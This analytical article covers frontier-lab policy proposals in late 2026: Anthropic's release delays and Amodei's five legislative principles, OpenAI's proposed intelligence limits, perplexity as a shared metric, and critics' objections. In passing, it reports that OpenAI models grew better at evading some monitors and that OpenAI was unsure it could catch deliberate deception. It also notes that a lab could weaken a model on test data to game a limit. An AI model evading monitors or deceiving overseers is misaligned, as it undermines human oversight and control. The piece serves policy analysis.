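Both companies released stronger models in the same month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

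These releases are consistent with real delays. Anthropic had finished pre-training its November models well before its delay began, so any gap in its releases will appear in 2027. OpenAI's pause may have held up GPT-6.2 Astra by a week or two, but the company has not said so. Judging by the releases, customers and rivals have noticed little of the delays so far.

Anthropic has since put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it can better detect misuse, and has postponed the full internal use of one model. A hold on releases protects the public from misuse but does not slow research inside the company. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to encryption, as Business Standard reported. Models like these could also help design their successors, and only the 14-day rule limits this use.

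### Amodei's five principles for a law

Anthropic can apply its measures only to itself, but in the same essay Amodei outlined a law that would apply similar measures to every frontier lab. The table lists each principle beside Anthropic's nearest existing practice, drawing on the summaries by Common Dreams (2026) and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

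| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block training or release | Outside tests, but no outsider can block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent evaluators | METR inside the company, with some limits |
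| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model works on its successor; an agency could extend it | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further | The delay of at least six weeks |

The power to block a model is the biggest change. The accord left every decision about training and release to the companies, as do the laws in California and New York. A regulator with this power could have ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to stop, even if their own policies allowed them to continue.

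Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. This would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act intact, whereas several bills in Congress would override parts of them.

thezvi agreed on both points but doubted that the first two principles would have much force. A company that wanted to get round a duty to assess risks could write a long report that revealed little, and the blogger could not see how to write a rule that would prevent it. Anthropic itself keeps two documents, one written for California's law and the other its Responsible Scaling Policy. The fourth principle is less open to this problem, since an inspector can count days more easily than judge a report. The inspector would still have to decide which models count as "much more capable", and what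 kinds of work help to improve the next one.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want to limit how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control a system that nobody could understand, even if it shared human aims perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

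The first threshold would require the company to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, because OpenAI had found that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were better than earlier models at evading some of its monitors.

The labs would agree on these standards among themselves. Altman and Brockman gave governments no particular role, and Diario TI notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had described pacing as a combination of collective action by the labs and government intervention, and promised concrete proposals soon, so the company may still add a role for the state. For now, the plan is a promise to act if rivals do. Altman called it a "high-level idea" in a post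 quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Their statement includes no test for when it would apply, and neither does Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

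### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity in a 22 November post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a model can narrow the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, its perplexity is 10, while a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

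To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each actual next token. Suppose the text has two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, which gives a more convenient scale on which lower is still better.

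| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Roughly equal choices per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The log-perplexities come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. All the scores are low because OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

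Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects that AI could make training methods advance faster than monitoring can improve as early as 2027. The first limit would have to be above 0.70 to apply before models gain the abilities he expects next. Neither he nor Altman has named a number, and Pachocki did not specify how to measure or verify the milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

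Perplexity is attractive mainly because it is hard to game. Companies can train a model for a particular exam and get a score that overstates its ability, but predicting unseen text well takes general ability, as Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) explains. A lab can also measure perplexity cheaply without an outside evaluator.

Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. A lower score does not translate directly into skill at a given task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Learning to reason step by step before answering also makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity.

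This last weakness is the most serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observed that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from training after the pre-training stage. If the labs had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, about where the pause letter drew its line, they could have built GPT-5.2 without breaking it. Perplexity has since begun to fall quickly again, so a limit would restrict more now. OpenAI does want to use perplexity alongside other tests, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

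Comparing scores between companies may be easier than the critics feared, since two labs can evidently use the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supported the idea and reported that a Microsoft model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But once many companies have a copy, any of them could train on it to improve its score, or leave its models weaker on that text to stay within the limit. An independent body would probably have to hold the text and run the tests.

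OpenAI took a risk by publishing the figures, since competitors can use them to judge how good its pre-training is. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a shared one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI and said that Anthropic had not disclosed as much.

### Are the delays long enough to matter?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that Amodei's proposed waits were too short. He thought nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

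Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. On those figures, a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. That is a considerable sacrifice for a company, but Yoon was talking about safety. In September, Amodei had wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, and six weeks is only about an eighth of one year.

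Yoon is also largely right about the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. It would limit how often a new model could start improving its successor, but not how large each improvement could be, so a lab could still speed up by making larger improvements each time. The fifth principle is meant to address this by setting safety thresholds. Its value depends on how strict they are, and Amodei has given only an outline.

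### Can anyone check?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day when pre-training starts. Outsiders can't check the 14-day rule either, since Anthropic decides which work is about safety and which is about capability. Much research is both. For example, an automated grader that catches a model cheating makes training safer, but it may also help the next model learn more.

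There is some evidence for the delay besides Amodei's essay. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, which said the company had recently put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's account of its September pause has less support of this kind, though the company did publish a detailed report on the incident.

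Anthropic could answer most of the objection with little effort. METR's evaluators inside the company could confirm the planned date, the actual start and whether Anthropic used any new model to work on its successor during the 14 days. Nobody appears to have published such a confirmation yet.

### The stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. The sale raised $107.3 billion at $83 a share. The shares had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November, but they rose roughly 7% to 11% on the morning of the announcement.

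The blog Tech Trenches suspected a publicity exercise, because Anthropic had treated the delay as a risk to investors before the listing and as proof of its leadership on safety afterwards. It also noted that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, far longer than six weeks, and had mentioned the cost only months later in a social media post. The prospectus rules out the worst version of the charge, that Anthropic hid a costly delay until it had sold the shares, though the timing may well have been convenient.

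The rise in the share price is weak evidence of motive. A major stock index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote. In September, well before the listing, Amodei had also argued for a slower pace.

### Who would benefit from the rules

In October 2025, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to the new essay. He argued that only the established labs could afford the lawyers such rules would require, so those labs would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

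The accusation does not fit the waiting period well. The wait would slow the leading labs most, because they have the best models to use in research, and a company that sells video tools would not have to wait at all. The accusation fits risk assessments, audits and licensed testers better, because a new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for all of them with much less revenue. Le Pogam's point about officials also deserves an answer, since a government with the power to block models could use it against companies it disliked. The Cato Institute had the same worry about the much weaker accord.

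Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, liked most of the essay but did not believe that Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. This record is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to make strong federal legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53 in 2025, which counts against Bullock's broader claim that all its lobbying has favoured weak oversight. Bullock proposed a fair test, in which someone writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

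### The case for a ban

On the evening the essay appeared, Representative Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders to ban superintelligence. Sanders compared Amodei's approach to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a more technical reason for thinking the plan would fail. They argued that scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator who judged models one by one would approve some dangerous ones. Companies could then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams.

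OpenAI's experience supports them. The company had judged its research environment safe before the September incident, and its monitoring tests on Astra had left it unsure whether it could catch deliberate deception. Officials enforcing a ban would face some of the same difficulty, because they would have to recognise superintelligence, or the bill's "precursor" traits, in a system before a company had finished building it. Halting all large training runs would avoid that problem, but it would also stop many safe models.

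Amodei's main reason for rejecting a halt is that authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. thezvi thought the American lead was large enough to make this objection weaker than it sounds, and wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. In the essay, Amodei also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both would be reasons to continue even if China stopped.
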